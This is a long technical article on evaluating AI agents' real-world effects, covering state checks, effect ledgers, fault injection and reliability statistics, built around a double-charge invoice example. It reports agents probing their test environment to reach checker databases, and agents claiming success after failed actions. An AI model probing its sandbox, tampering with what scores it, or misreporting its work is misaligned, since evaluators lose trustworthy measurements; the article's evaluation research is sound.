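| The effect ledger | Every charge that the service executed | What the customer sees and what the agent said |

When the last two are unavailable, several weaker signals together may be enough if their errors are independent. On AndroidWorld, the judge given the final screenshot passed 69.7 percent of successful runs and 15.4 percent of failed ones, a likelihood ratio of 4.5. If half of an agent's runs succeed, a pass raises the probability of success from 50 to 82 percent. A pass from a second signal with the same ratio and entirely independent errors would raise it to 95 percent, because the ratios of independent signals multiply.

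Signals are often less independent than they look. Three screenshots of the same browser window can all show the same premature "Paid" label. If the agent reports that the invoice is paid because it has seen the label, its reply adds no new evidence. Multiplying likelihood ratios for all four signals would produce near certainty about a charge that may not exist. An email from the payment provider is more useful because it doesn't depend on the agent's browser, and so is a new session opened an hour later. The card statement is better still for finding a double charge, because it lists each payment separately.

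VeriCUA's rules for live environments offer a workable model. The judge can confirm that a requirement was met from one direct reading of stored data, such as a file or database record. A screenshot can support that reading but can't replace it. To conclude that a requirement was not met, the judge needs two separate pieces of evidence, because with a single query it may have looked in the wrong place. Images are still useful under these rules. In a test on AndroidWorld runs, no single pass of the judge agreed with the official verdicts more than 79.1 percent of the time, but combining three ordinary passes with one that also examined images raised agreement to 87 percent.

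The amount of evidence an evaluator needs depends on how serious a wrong verdict would be. For a filter on a list, a screenshot taken after the agent presses Apply is enough. For a payment on a third-party site, an evaluator might require a matching entry in a new session and on the card statement, regardless of the agent's reply. If the evidence is insufficient, the evaluator can leave the run undecided. VeriCUA gave a verdict on between 70 and 82 percent of live runs, depending on the environment, and those verdicts were right 89 to 95 percent of the time. Results should list undecided runs separately, because counting them as failures would penalize the agent for evidence that the evaluator did not collect.

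## Checking the stored state

An evaluator who can read the billing table still needs something to compare it with. Evaluators use four kinds of check:

- A *reference comparison* sets the end state beside the state that a correct run would leave. The evaluator usually obtains the reference by carrying out a correct solution on a fresh copy of the database. The comparison finds extra, missing and altered records anywhere in the data it covers, but it also rejects a correct result that differs from the reference.
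- A *condition list* is a program that tests particular facts, such as "invoice 1042 has exactly one standing 40-dollar charge". It accepts every end state in which those facts hold, including states with damage that nobody wrote a condition for.
- A *ledger check* reads the effect ledger, so it also finds effects that the agent later reversed. It depends on logging inside the services and can't detect a change that bypasses them.
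- An *inferred state* is a language model's reconstruction, from the transcript, of what the database should contain. It requires no access to the services, but it misses whatever the transcript leaves out.

### The charge under each check

In the table below, the condition list requires exactly one standing charge to the right customer and exactly one receipt. The ledger check requires one executed charge, one sent receipt and nothing else.

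| What the services executed | Reference comparison | Condition list | Ledger check | Inferred state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One charge and one receipt | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Two charges | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail only if the transcript shows both |
| Two charges, one refunded | Depends on the records kept | Wrong pass | Fail | Probably a wrong pass |
| One charge, to the wrong customer | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail if the model notices the customer number |
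| One charge and no receipt | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail, unless the email tool reported success |

The condition list passes the refunded double charge because it counts only charges that haven't been refunded. A reference comparison finds an extra row if the billing table keeps the refunded charge and marks it "refunded", but it finds no difference if it covers only unrefunded charges or the customer's balance. An evaluator can therefore often fix an end-state check by including the refund history. This doesn't help with email, because an agent that sends two receipts and permanently deletes one copy leaves only one message in the sent folder.

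The wording of a condition list affects which errors it catches. "At least one charge" would pass a run with the double charge. Even "exactly one charge for this invoice" would pass a run in which the agent charged the right customer and then charged a stranger for a different invoice.

A ledger must record effects rather than requests. *AgentEval* (Gao, 2026) describes a run in which an agent working for a user called alice tried to resolve a support ticket in the name of "audit". The simulated service refused the request, and its data did not change. The agent then used the correct name and resolved the ticket. A ledger that counted the refused request would have recorded a violation that never took place.

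### Comparing the whole database

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a simulated workplace with 507 tasks at five fictional companies, including a retailer, an insurer and a bank. The agent talks to a simulated user and acts on databases that the harness resets before every attempt. Afterwards, a program compares the databases with a single reference state. It first compares hashes, short fingerprints computed from the data, and then lists the fields that differ. Claude Opus 5, the best of the models tested, passed 66.5 percent of attempts.

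To find out what the comparison adds, Li and colleagues took 79,853 failed runs by 12 models and applied three weaker checks to them:

| Weaker check | Failed runs it would pass (percent) |
|---|---|
| The final message declares the work done and asks no question | 84.9 |
| The same, and the agent made at least one state-changing call | 80.9 |
| The same, and the last tool result contains no error | 67.2 |

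The strictest of these would pass 53,697 failed runs. Only 41,827 runs in the same collection succeeded, so at most 44 percent of the runs it passed would be real successes. This calculation assumes the database comparison is correct, so it doesn't measure how often the comparison is wrong.

In one failed run, a bank employee asked for better access to an internal application. The tool returned an error because the employee already had basic access, which the agent should have revoked first. The agent replied that it had updated the access. The comparison found a missing support ticket and 12 access records instead of 13.

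The failed runs also show why an evaluator should check for more than the required records. Extra, unintended effects appeared in 43.3 percent of the failed runs and missing effects in 25.4 percent. A condition list that tested only for required records would not detect the extra effects, although it would catch other errors in many of the runs that had them.

In 30 of the tasks, a language model also checks a required property of the agent's reply, such as whether it keeps certain information confidential. The other 477 tasks have no check on the reply, so an agent that made the right change but misreported it would pass. In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, Hsu and Lu (2026) checked both the database and the reply in 252 runs of customer-service tasks. Ten runs passed the database check but failed the reply check.

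### Copies of services and real applications

A check on a simulated database is only as realistic as the simulation. In *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built copies of five office services (Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, Google Docs and Google Drive) and compared the copies' responses with recordings from real accounts. The comparison exposed 11 recurring types of bug. A program grades each of ClawsBench's 44 tasks by comparing database snapshots from before and after the run.

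The copies leave out delays, rate limits and simultaneous users, so a snapshot taken when the agent stops is always current. In a mail service whose sent folder updates late, the same snapshot could miss a message the agent had just sent. The score also depends only on the final data, so it may miss actions that the agent reversed. If an agent gave an outsider access to a confidential file and withdrew it a minute later, the stored permissions might look unchanged even though the outsider could have copied the file.

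*STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu et al., 2026) instead lets agents work in real calendar, email, reminder and notes applications. For each of its 40 tasks, a program compares the final state with a hidden solution. Real applications sometimes fail to respond to the grader too, so a language model can take over the grading, but only when the program can't run, times out or can't read a required field because the evaluator's own tools are unstable.

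This guard matters because a model and a program may grade by different standards. If a model graded only the runs with unstable applications, some of the variation in scores would come from the change of grader. Evaluators who use a model as a fallback should therefore report which runs it graded.

A program that reads the state of real applications also has to read every detail the task depends on. Liang and colleagues give example snapshot commands that retrieve the names of reminders and the titles of notes. A snapshot with only this information would look the same if a reminder had the wrong date or a note had no text.

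Liang and colleagues also created a variant in which agents describe the changes in text instead of making them. Two models scored 6.9 and 4.8 points higher on it. In the seven of 80 comparisons where the run with real applications broke down during execution, the text version scored 77 points higher on average. Part of this gap arises because describing a calendar entry is easier than creating one, but the gap also shows that a score based on descriptions can hide an agent's failure to make the changes.

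### Letting a language model keep the books

Realistic simulations take a lot of work to build. AppWorld took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the database with language models. One model simulates the tools. Another, the *state tracker*, reads the transcript after each tool call and writes down what the database would now contain. A third reads the conversation and compares the tracker's final record with the expected state.

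The researchers, who work at the payment company PayPal, summarise their validation as more than 90 percent agreement between humans and the judge. For whether the agent completed its goal, however, agreement among the judge and two human experts was 82.7 percent on 50 conversations. It was 94.7 percent for each of two other questions, about whether the simulated tools and the simulated user had invented facts. The average of the three is 90.7 percent, but only the lowest figure concerns the verdict on the agent. (The researchers describe it as the share of conversations on which all three agreed. Since 82.7 percent of 50 is not a whole number, it may instead be an average over pairs of raters.)

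In a separate test, human annotators judged the tracker correct on 46 of 50 state changes (92 percent). With a sample this size, the true rate could plausibly be between 81 and 97 percent.

Switching the judge to Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered the scores of all five agents in the comparison by 5 to 12 points but did not change their ranking. The method therefore seems better suited to comparing agents during development than to checking whether a particular run succeeded.

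The tracker is least suitable for ambiguous outcomes because it records a change only when the tool result reports success. This causes no conflict in Chuang and colleagues' benchmark, because no other database exists. With transcripts from a real billing service, however, the same rule could miss a charge. If a charge went through but its reply was lost, and the agent then repeated the call successfully, the tracker would record one charge although the customer had paid twice. A more careful model would not solve this, because the transcript doesn't show whether the first charge went through.

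### How to test whether a change persists

A correct reading of the wrong moment, or of the agent's own window, can still mislead. To test whether the charge and the receipt persist, the evaluator should save a snapshot of all records before the run and then follow these steps:

1. Stop the agent and let pending actions finish. In a simulation, move the clock forward until no request is waiting. With a real service, wait for the longest documented delay. If the service documents none, choose a waiting time and report it.
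2. Wait out any documented read delay, counting from the last moment at which an action could have taken effect.
3. Read the records through a path that the agent did not use, such as a direct database query or a second account.
4. Reopen the application or start a new session, without saving anything on the agent's behalf.
5. Compare unrelated records with their values before the run.

A check that runs too early can miss a real error or report a false one. Suppose an agent repeats a timed-out charge and stops at second 60, and the original charge goes through at second 90. A check at second 60 finds one charge and passes the run, but the customer will pay twice. If the sent folder lags, an early check can report a receipt as missing when the service has already sent it.

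The separate path in step 3 must actually be independent. A website and a reporting tool, for example, may both read from the same out-of-date copy of the billing table, so their agreement would prove little. The evaluator can test for this before the agent runs by adding a charge directly to the main table and measuring how long each path takes to show it.

For step 5, the evaluator needs to know which fields change without any action by the agent, such as a customer's last login time. Liang and colleagues build each starting environment twice and compare the two snapshots before they accept a task. They do this to make sure the task is reproducible, but the comparison also reveals some of these fields. Leaving an environment idle for the length of a run would reveal others.

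### How checkers go wrong

Many checkers fail because they accept only one of several correct results. If the user asks the agent to charge the customer "this week", a charge on Tuesday and a charge on Thursday are both right, but a reference state contains only one date. Li and colleagues exclude tasks with several defensible outcomes from Thinkingbox. This keeps the grading clear, but the results provide little evidence about work that has more than one good solution. An evaluator who wants to include such tasks can store several reference states or use a condition that accepts any date in the week.

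A check can also be too strict about details. The billing service generates a new charge number in every run, and two agents will word the same receipt differently. Either difference would change a hash of the entire database, so the evaluator has to leave these fields out of the hash or test them separately. In STAGE-Claw, 75 percent of the runs that did not pass contained a format error, such as a wrong file name or a missing field. These runs often had other faults, so the figure doesn't show how many failed because of format alone. Scoring format separately would show this.

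The opposite fault is a condition that already holds before the agent acts. "The customer has not paid twice" and "no other record has changed" are both true at the start of the invoice task. To address this, ClawsBench scores its 24 safety tasks from −1 to 1, with harmful actions scoring below zero and an agent that does nothing scoring 0. Li and colleagues also report how often agents finish these tasks safely. In the main test, most of the six models took no unsafe actions when given no instructions on using the services, but they also completed almost none of the tasks.

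*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) turns faults of this kind into a checklist. Evaluators can use it to check whether solving a task requires the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure, and whether a pass means that the agent solved the task. In SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, some tasks have too few tests, so incorrect code can pass. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, some requests should lead to no change in the database, and an agent that returned empty replies passed 38 percent of the airline tasks. An evaluator can prevent this by requiring the agent to explain its refusal or record it on a support ticket.

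A task description can be wrong even when the check of the stored state is correct. Hsu and Lu adapted 18 tasks from τ-bench and confirmed that replaying the reference solution produced the original end state in every case. After their first batch of runs, they audited the task descriptions and found that eight misrepresented the original, always in the part about the simulated customer. They corrected the descriptions and repeated 384 of their 864 runs. Comparing databases can't reveal this kind of mistake, because an agent that never receives a necessary fact looks like one that failed to ask for it.

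Missing log entries are especially dangerous for a ledger check, because if the second charge is missing, it looks as if there was only one. The evaluator can test for gaps by applying every ledger entry to the starting snapshot and comparing the result with the end state. Gao's checker does something similar by looking for a recorded action that explains each changed value. But the test misses gaps that cancel out, such as when a charge and its refund are both missing from the ledger.

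The agent must also have no access to the checker. All six models in ClawsBench probed the test environment in some runs, for example by listing its settings or trying to open its databases. ClawsBench stores the task files where the agent's account cannot read them. A ledger needs the same protection, or an agent could read or alter the record that decides its score.

### Testing the checker with scripted agents

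An evaluator can find most of these faults before testing any model. The method is to replace the agent with short scripts whose correct verdicts are known and run the checker on the results:

| Script | Correct verdict | What a different verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Charges once and emails a receipt | Pass | The check is too strict, or the environment is broken |
| Does the same in another order, with a differently worded receipt | Pass | The check demands one particular solution |
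| Does nothing | Fail | The conditions already hold at the start |
| Does nothing and reports success | Fail | The grader relies on the reply |
| Charges twice | Fail | The check tests for "at least one" charge |
| Charges twice and refunds one payment | Fail on exactly-once success | The check reads only the end state |
| Charges the right customer and a stranger | Fail | The check ignores unrelated records |
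| Charges once, after which the evaluator deletes the ledger | Undetermined | The checker treats missing evidence as a result |

The second script may change the order of actions only where the task allows it. For example, it might look up the customer's address before charging the card instead of afterwards. The evaluator should also run the scripts with delayed actions, because a checker that works on clean runs may still read the billing table too early.

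Scripts test only the errors that the evaluator thought of, so the checker also needs testing on real runs. Gao wrote a second checker independently of the first and compared their verdicts on 30 complete runs. They agreed on all 30, but only after Gao corrected the second checker, which had required a tool result for every action even though the harness records some refused actions without one. This mistake had affected its verdicts on six runs, five of which the first checker had passed. Gao applied the correction to all the runs and kept both versions.

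Complete agreement on 30 runs is limited evidence that two checkers would agree on other runs. If they disagree on a share *d* of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no disagreement in *n* runs is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. For *n* = 30, this chance is still 5 percent when *d* is about 9.5 percent. Gao's runs also come from only three types of task, so they are not fully independent. Two programs can also agree because they share a misunderstanding, so a person should read at least some of the passed and failed runs.

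### When to record "undetermined"

Gao's rule limits a verdict to what the retained evidence supports. A run passes if the evidence establishes that the agent met every requirement, and it fails if the evidence establishes a violation. Otherwise, the result is unknown. An established violation means the run fails even if other evidence is missing. For instance, if the billing table shows two charges still in place, the run fails whether or not the evaluator can read the sent folder.

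Some runs may be decidable on one score and not on another:

| Evidence after the run | Task success | Exactly-once success |
|---|---|---|
| One standing charge and one receipt, complete ledger with no duplicates | Pass | Pass |
| One standing charge and one receipt, ledger missing | Pass | Undetermined |
| Two standing charges and one receipt, ledger missing | Pass | Fail |
| One standing charge, sent folder unavailable, ledger missing | Undetermined | Undetermined |

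(Task success here has the meaning it has in LIMBO, where a duplicate doesn't count against it.)

Gao tested what happens without this rule on 192 runs of τ-bench tasks in which a customer returns a product. The agent had handled the return correctly in 187 of them. Gao then hid the fields needed to verify the return and ran the checker again. The basic version marked all 192 runs as failures, including the 187 correct ones, while a version that first tested whether the evidence was complete marked them all as unknown.

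Evidence can also be intact but belong to a different run or task, like a complete billing log from yesterday's run. Gao made 48 alterations to copies of stored evidence, many of which changed the run or task the evidence referred to. A check that only confirmed the files were undamaged accepted 36 of the altered copies, while the full check rejected all of them. Each log should therefore include identifiers for the run, the task version and the checker version.

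Interrupted runs need their own category because an evaluator can't judge work that the harness cut short, but the cause of each interruption has to be clear. Thinkingbox counts system errors as failed attempts, so a model may be penalized for a network fault. Gao lists two interrupted runs separately. Both ended in a conflict because the agent had reused an identifier with different request parameters, so they could arguably count as the agent's failures. If an evaluator excludes such runs from the total, an agent that crashes on hard tasks will look better than one that attempts them and fails.

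Evaluators should not mark a run "undetermined" because they forgot to define a requirement. In some of Gao's tasks, the agent had to ask the owner a question before creating a document. Five runs ended as unknown because nobody answered and the rules did not define what the agent should do in that case. On the invoice task, the evaluator could decide in advance that an agent acts correctly if it asks which customer to charge, gets no answer and charges nobody. The run would then pass without further evidence.

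The remaining undetermined runs widen the range of possible success rates. If the definite verdicts are correct, the true rate lies between *p*/*N* and (*p* + *u*)/*N*, where *p* is the number of runs that pass, *u* the number undetermined and *N* the total. When Gao hid evidence from 96 of the 192 return runs, 92 of the rest were confirmed successes, so the range was 47.9 to 97.9 percent. Reporting only the decided runs would have given 95.8 percent (92 of 96) without showing that evidence was missing for half of the runs.

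## Designing the faults and measuring their effect

Suppose an agent charges the customer exactly once in 60 percent of runs where the charging tool times out. To interpret that figure, an evaluator has to know where the timeout was placed, when it fired and how often the agent succeeds without it.

### Where to place a fault

| Place | Example on the invoice task | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| In the service | The service charges the card, but the reply is lost | Whether the agent can finish without charging twice |
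| In the returned text | The invoice reads 55 dollars instead of 40 | Whether the agent notices wrong or missing content |
| In the harness | The harness drops the invoice number from a correct call | Whether the agent can work around faulty software between it and the tool |
| In the connection to the model | The model's provider refuses a request halfway through the run | Mainly whether the harness can resume without repeating actions |

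Where a fault is injected limits which hidden outcomes are possible. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) wraps the tools in a layer that simulates a timeout or rate limit by returning an error message without running the tool. Repeating the call is therefore always safe, and an agent that retries without checking whether the first call took effect does as well as one that checks. To test for double charges, the evaluator has to let the service execute the charge and then withhold the reply.

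Faults that introduce wrong values should change only the returned text. Kraishan lets each affected call run normally, then corrupts the result the agent receives, so the database stays correct and a second read can reveal the error.

Faults in the harness are easy to mistake for the model's own errors. If the harness drops an argument from a correct call, the service logs a malformed call, and only the model's raw output shows that the model's original call was correct.

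Evaluators most often want to keep the connection to the model free of faults, because a failure there reveals little about the model's judgement. Such a failure can still have a large effect. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a simulated phone environment where the clock keeps running while the model generates its answer. On tasks with deadlines, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting succeeded in 0 percent of runs, but in 34.4 percent when generation took no simulated time. The clock pauses when the provider is down or limiting requests, so that real outages don't add to these delays.

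### When the fault fires

A fault can fire on a particular call, after a set point in the run, or at random.

LIMBO's faults fire on the *n*-th call that matches a given tool and arguments, which suits tasks where the evaluator knows which action matters.

Injecting a fault at a set point in the task works when no single call is decisive, but the fault can fire earlier than intended. Kraishan's faults fire on the first suitable call at or after step *T*/2, where *T* is the number of user messages in the task. Because one message often leads to several calls, the typical fault fired at step 3, although the reference solutions had a median of 7 calls. Faults that waited for a specific tool fired later, at a median of step 5, so fault type and timing were partly confounded.

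With random timing, each call fails with probability *p*, and a run of *n* calls contains at least one fault with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In Gupta's medium setting, *p* is 17.5 percent, so the chance of a fault is 32 percent in a run with two calls and 62 percent in a run with five. A single score therefore combines runs with and without faults. Random timing also penalises careful agents, because listing the charges before repeating one takes more calls and so exposes the agent to more faults.

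When each tool call can fail at random, a long task will almost certainly include some failures. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a partly filled timetable, menu or shopping list to complete under constraints. The evaluator can adjust the number of gaps and misleading candidates. In one experiment, using only the course timetables and one model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the researchers rejected each tool call with a probability of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Performance dropped noticeably at 0.1 and further at 0.3, especially on tasks with many gaps and misleading candidates.

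This model averaged 156 steps per task in the main experiment, so a rate of 0.1 would mean about 16 rejected calls in a typical run. The experiment therefore measures whether an agent can keep working through repeated interruptions, rather than whether it can recover from a single failed charge. The main benchmark also has only one course timetable for each combination of gaps and misleading candidates, so the finding about which tasks are most affected may be based on very few tasks.

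### What makes a fault fair

A fair fault leaves the agent a way to succeed, or at least a correct way to stop. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, built this requirement into ToolBench-X, a benchmark of 1,106 tasks. They began with working tools and known answers and then introduced five kinds of hazard:

- The tool's documentation no longer matches how it works.
- A correct call is altered on its way to the tool.
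- The tool times out or crashes.
- The result arrives in an unexpected format.
- Several sources give conflicting or incomplete information.

A program checked each of 1,250 candidate tasks by running the original solution with working tools and a planned recovery with faulty ones. Both gave the right answer for 1,142 tasks. The researchers inspected the rest by hand and repaired or removed them.

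The best of twelve models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3 percent of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 solved 45.3 percent. On a sample of 200 tasks, five models scored roughly 35 to 50 points higher without the hazards. When Tian and colleagues let the models retry the tasks they had failed, ten extra rounds of interaction raised the scores by 3.5 to 11.5 points, while a short explanation of what was wrong with the tools raised them by 25.5 to 35.5 points. The researchers conclude that agents can often recover but fail to diagnose the problem.

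Another possibility is that the tool results don't give the agent enough information to work out the recovery path, which the program that checked for one already knew. If two services give different balances for a customer and nothing indicates which is out of date, the agent can only guess. The explanation may then supply a fact that the agent could not have found in the environment. An evaluator can check for this by giving a person exactly what the agent receives and asking them to solve the task.

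When a service is permanently down, the agent can't complete the task, but stopping and telling the user is a correct result. The grader has to accept it, or the test will reward agents for reporting a charge that never happened.

The tool's response must not give away anything the agent isn't supposed to know. Tian and colleagues searched the prompts, tool descriptions and error messages for the correct answer, including versions with different spacing, punctuation or units. When a test leaves it unclear whether a charge went through, the timeout message must have the same wording and arrive after the same delay in either case. A message that mentions a "simulated fault" would reveal that the agent is being tested.

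The fault also has to affect a call that the agent makes, so Kraishan chose the tools for two of the faults from each task's reference solution. Those faults still fired in only 71 and 74 percent of trials. Before testing any model, Kraishan ran a program to confirm that clean runs contained no injected faults, that each fault fired exactly once, and that corrupted results left the database unchanged.

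Finally, the evaluator needs a matching run without the fault to isolate the fault's effect. Gaia2's Noise test takes 160 scenarios from the main benchmark and adds random tool failures, changed tool signatures and distractions such as spam emails. GPT-5 at its high setting scored 35.4 percent over three runs per scenario, and most models scored below 20 percent. The same model averaged 48.2 percent on the benchmark's five core categories, but these cover 800 scenarios, so the 12.8-point gap may partly reflect which scenarios are in the Noise test. The score also doesn't separate the effect of failing tools from that of spam.

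### Injected and natural faults

Agents also meet faults that nobody planned. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) offers 1,000 tasks on 36 real servers with 220 tools, partly because results from imitation tools may not predict performance in practice. Real servers can fail in ways a test designer might not think of, with badly worded error messages and several problems at once.

An evaluator can't make a real server fail in the same way for every model. If the billing service is unreliable while one model is being tested, that model may look worse than the others. The evaluator also may not know whether a timed-out action went through, and has no matching run without the failure for comparison. Rare faults also take many runs to collect. If one charge in 1,000 times out, an evaluator needs about 30,000 charges to observe 30 timeouts, while fault injection produces 30 timeouts in 30 runs.

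Natural faults can distort scores without anyone noticing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* warns that a bug in an evaluation can make an agent look less capable than it is, and recommends reading transcripts as well as counting passes. In 6,390 runs of cybersecurity tasks, one agent set off its provider's policy filter in 30 percent of its attempts, which a pass rate would count as failures of ability.

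How often such failures occur depends heavily on the system. Kumar and Pandey found truncation markers in just under 1 percent of tool results, while the harness that Sehgal and colleagues studied truncated about a third. Both figures come from test runs, not from agents serving customers. Researchers chose the failure rates in ReliabilityBench and AgentCE-Bench, so those rates don't show how often a real charge times out.

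For the same reason, there is little support for Gupta's advice to expect 70 to 80 percent success in production from an agent that scores 90 percent on a benchmark. A service that fails on one call in 10,000 would cause far less damage than one that fails on 17.5 percent of calls.

A company can combine its service logs with the results of fault injection to estimate how many double charges a fault will cause. Let *N* be the number of charges, *q* the share that meet the fault in the logs, and *d* the share of injected faults that lead to a double charge. The expected number of double charges is *Nqd*. With 100,000 charges a month, a late commit on one in 5,000 and a double charge in half of those cases, the company should expect about ten a month. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the injected fault matches the real one, so it helps to copy error messages and delays from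 the logs.

### Comparing runs with and without the fault

In Kraishan's tests, 63.3 percent of clean runs matched another clean run, compared with 59.6 percent of runs with a timeout. To separate the timeout's effect from the ordinary variation between clean runs, we can assume that it prevents a share *d* of runs from ever matching and leaves the others unaffected. Then 0.633 × (1 − *d*) = 0.596, so *d* is about 6 percent. With a missing tool, 39.9 percent of runs matched, so *d* is about 37 percent.

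Even the 6 percent is uncertain, and the timeout may have done moderate damage or none. If the 379 runs with a timeout and the 384 clean runs had all been independent, the 95 percent interval for the difference would run from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 3.

A narrower measure can reduce the noise. Li ran 868 of LIMBO's episodes twice under identical conditions. In 96 percent of them, the agent duplicated an action in both runs or in neither. An evaluator interested in double charges should therefore count charges rather than compare whole databases with an earlier run.

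Small differences between faults need the same caution. Gupta tested each type of fault on 20 tasks with two agent designs and two runs of each, for 80 runs per type:

| Faults in the run | Successful runs out of 80 | Success rate (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 79 | 98.75 |
| Partial responses only | 78 | 97.5 |
| Mixed | 77 | 96.25 |
| Rate limits only | 75 | 93.75 |

Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but they caused only four more failures than timeouts. Even if all the runs were independent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five. Gupta also reports that faults lowered reliability by 7.5 points for one agent design and 10 points for the other. These drops are hard to reconcile with the reported success rates, which were 96.9 percent without faults and 96.25 percent under mixed faults.

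### Runs in which the fault never fired

If an agent never makes the affected call, the evaluator can't tell how it would have handled the fault. Leaving such runs out seems reasonable, but it can distort the comparison with clean runs. Suppose that the agent lists the customer's charges in 71 of 100 runs, and that the fault affects this call:

| Runs | Successes without the fault | Successes with the fault |
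|---|---|---|
| 71 runs in which the agent lists the charges | 55 (77 percent) | 40 (56 percent) |
| 29 runs in which it does not | 5 (17 percent) | 5 (17 percent) |
| All 100 runs | 60 (60 percent) | 45 (45 percent) |

Among runs where the agent lists the charges, the fault lowers the agent's rate by 21 points. Comparing the 56 percent with the clean rate for all runs, 60 percent, gives a loss of only four points, because the agent does better in runs where it lists the charges, whether or not there is a fault.

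The correct comparison includes only runs that reach the point where the fault fires, in both the clean and faulted versions of the task. In clean runs, the harness can record when the fault would have fired, without triggering it. The runs that reach this point are comparable because the two versions are identical until then. An evaluator should report the share of runs that reached it, the effect among those runs (21 points here) and the effect across all runs (15 points).

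Kraishan reports how often each fault fired, but compares the runs in which the tool went missing with clean runs in general. The 37 percent estimate above may therefore be too high or too low.

### Why 100 runs may count as 20

Runs of the same task tend to have similar outcomes. If an agent misreads one invoice because of its layout, it will probably misread it again, so ten runs on that invoice give less information than one run on each of ten invoices.

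Li adjusts for this with an *effective sample size*, the number of independent runs that would give the same precision:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the total number of runs, *m* the average number of runs per task and *ρ* the correlation between runs of the same task, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 100 runs on five tasks and a *ρ* of 0.2, the effective sample size is 100 / (1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 21. Raising it above 5/0.2, or 25, would require more tasks, however many times the same five were run.

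If Kraishan's 384 clean runs were independent, the 95 percent interval around the 63.3 percent match rate would be roughly 58 to 68 percent. Kraishan instead calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing whole tasks at random, which keeps related runs together, and obtained 53 to 73 percent, so the 384 runs are about as informative as 90 independent ones. Li cautions that this method becomes unreliable with very few tasks, such as LIMBO's twelve templates.

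### Success every time and success at least once

Two agents can have the same average success rate but very different reliability. For example, Agents A and B might both succeed in 80 percent of runs over ten invoices. Agent A has an 80 percent chance of success on each invoice, while Agent B always succeeds on eight and always fails on the other two.

| Measure over five runs per invoice | Agent A (percent) | Agent B (percent) |
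|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80 | 80 |
| Success in all five runs | 33 | 80 |
| Success in at least one run | over 99 | 80 |

Researchers usually call success in all *k* runs *pass^k* and success in at least one run *pass@k*. Pass@k is useful when someone can try several times and keep the best result, as when drafting a program. For payments, pass^k is the relevant measure because a later success doesn't undo a double charge.

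*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten runs on about 78 percent of desktop tasks, but succeeded in all ten runs on only about 36 percent.

Evaluators can estimate both measures for a smaller *k* than the number of runs they have. If *c* of *n* runs succeed, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, then

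pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

for that task, and the evaluator averages the results over all tasks. With eight successes in ten runs and *k* = 3, pass^k is 56/120, or 47 percent, and pass@k is 100 percent, since any three runs must include a success.

Evaluators still need repeated runs after removing randomness from the model. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made the models' word choice deterministic, the share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 12.5 to 18.0 percent for OpenCUA but fell from 22.2 to 16.6 percent for a Qwen model. Clearer instructions helped more consistently. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to state what counted as success, GPT-5's rate rose from 45.4 to 57.6 percent. Some apparent unreliability therefore comes from vague tasks, which an evaluator should fix before adding faults.

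The same researchers compare a fault with the clean condition by counting the tasks that change category. Suppose that 12 tasks succeed in every clean run but not in every run with the fault, and 3 tasks do the reverse. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, gives (12 − 3)² / (12 + 3) = 5.4, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 percent level. Tasks that are equally easy or hard in both conditions do not affect the result.

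### A complete test for the charge

The following specification applies these rules to the invoice task. The instruction reads: "Customer 118 has one unpaid invoice, for 40 dollars. Charge the customer for it and email them a receipt." It omits any request to act exactly once, because Li found that such a request makes agents more careful.

The customer has 400 invoices of 60 characters each. The evaluator prepares 30 versions of the data, here called *worlds*, with different names, numbers and positions for the unpaid invoice, which always comes after row 100. The agent may make up to 40 tool calls and has these tools:

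| Tool | Contract |
|---|---|
| `list_invoices` | Always current; can filter by status or return one page at a time |
| `create_charge` | Accepts an optional idempotency key and executes each key at most once, even if an earlier request with that key is still waiting; executes a request within five minutes of sending or never |
| `list_charges` | Always current, but does not show waiting requests |
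| `send_email` | Takes a customer number and a text; accepts no key and cannot recall a message |
| `search_sent` | Up to two minutes behind |
| `wait` | Moves the simulated clock forward |
| `ask_operator` | Answers after 15 simulated minutes; the operator can see waiting requests |

The tool descriptions state all of these guarantees. Every world runs under six conditions:

| Condition | What the evaluator changes | What the agent receives | Permitted recovery |
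|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | Nothing | Normal results | None needed |
| Malformed | The service now requires `invoice_ref`, while the description still has `invoice_id` | An error that gives the new name | Correct the name and call again |
| Oversized | The harness's limit falls from 30,000 to 6,000 characters | Whole records and a notice such as "Showing 98 of 400 invoices. Filter by status or ask for the next page." | Filter the list or read further pages |
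| Ambiguous, request lost | The service never receives the charge | A timeout after ten seconds | See below |
| Ambiguous, reply lost | The service charges the card at once | The same timeout | See below |
| Ambiguous, late commit | The service charges the card 90 seconds after the agent sent the request | The same timeout | See below |

The full list fits within the normal limit of 30,000 characters, so the clean condition serves as the baseline for all the others. The timeout occurs once, on the first valid charge for the right invoice. The renamed field and the lower limit apply throughout the run.

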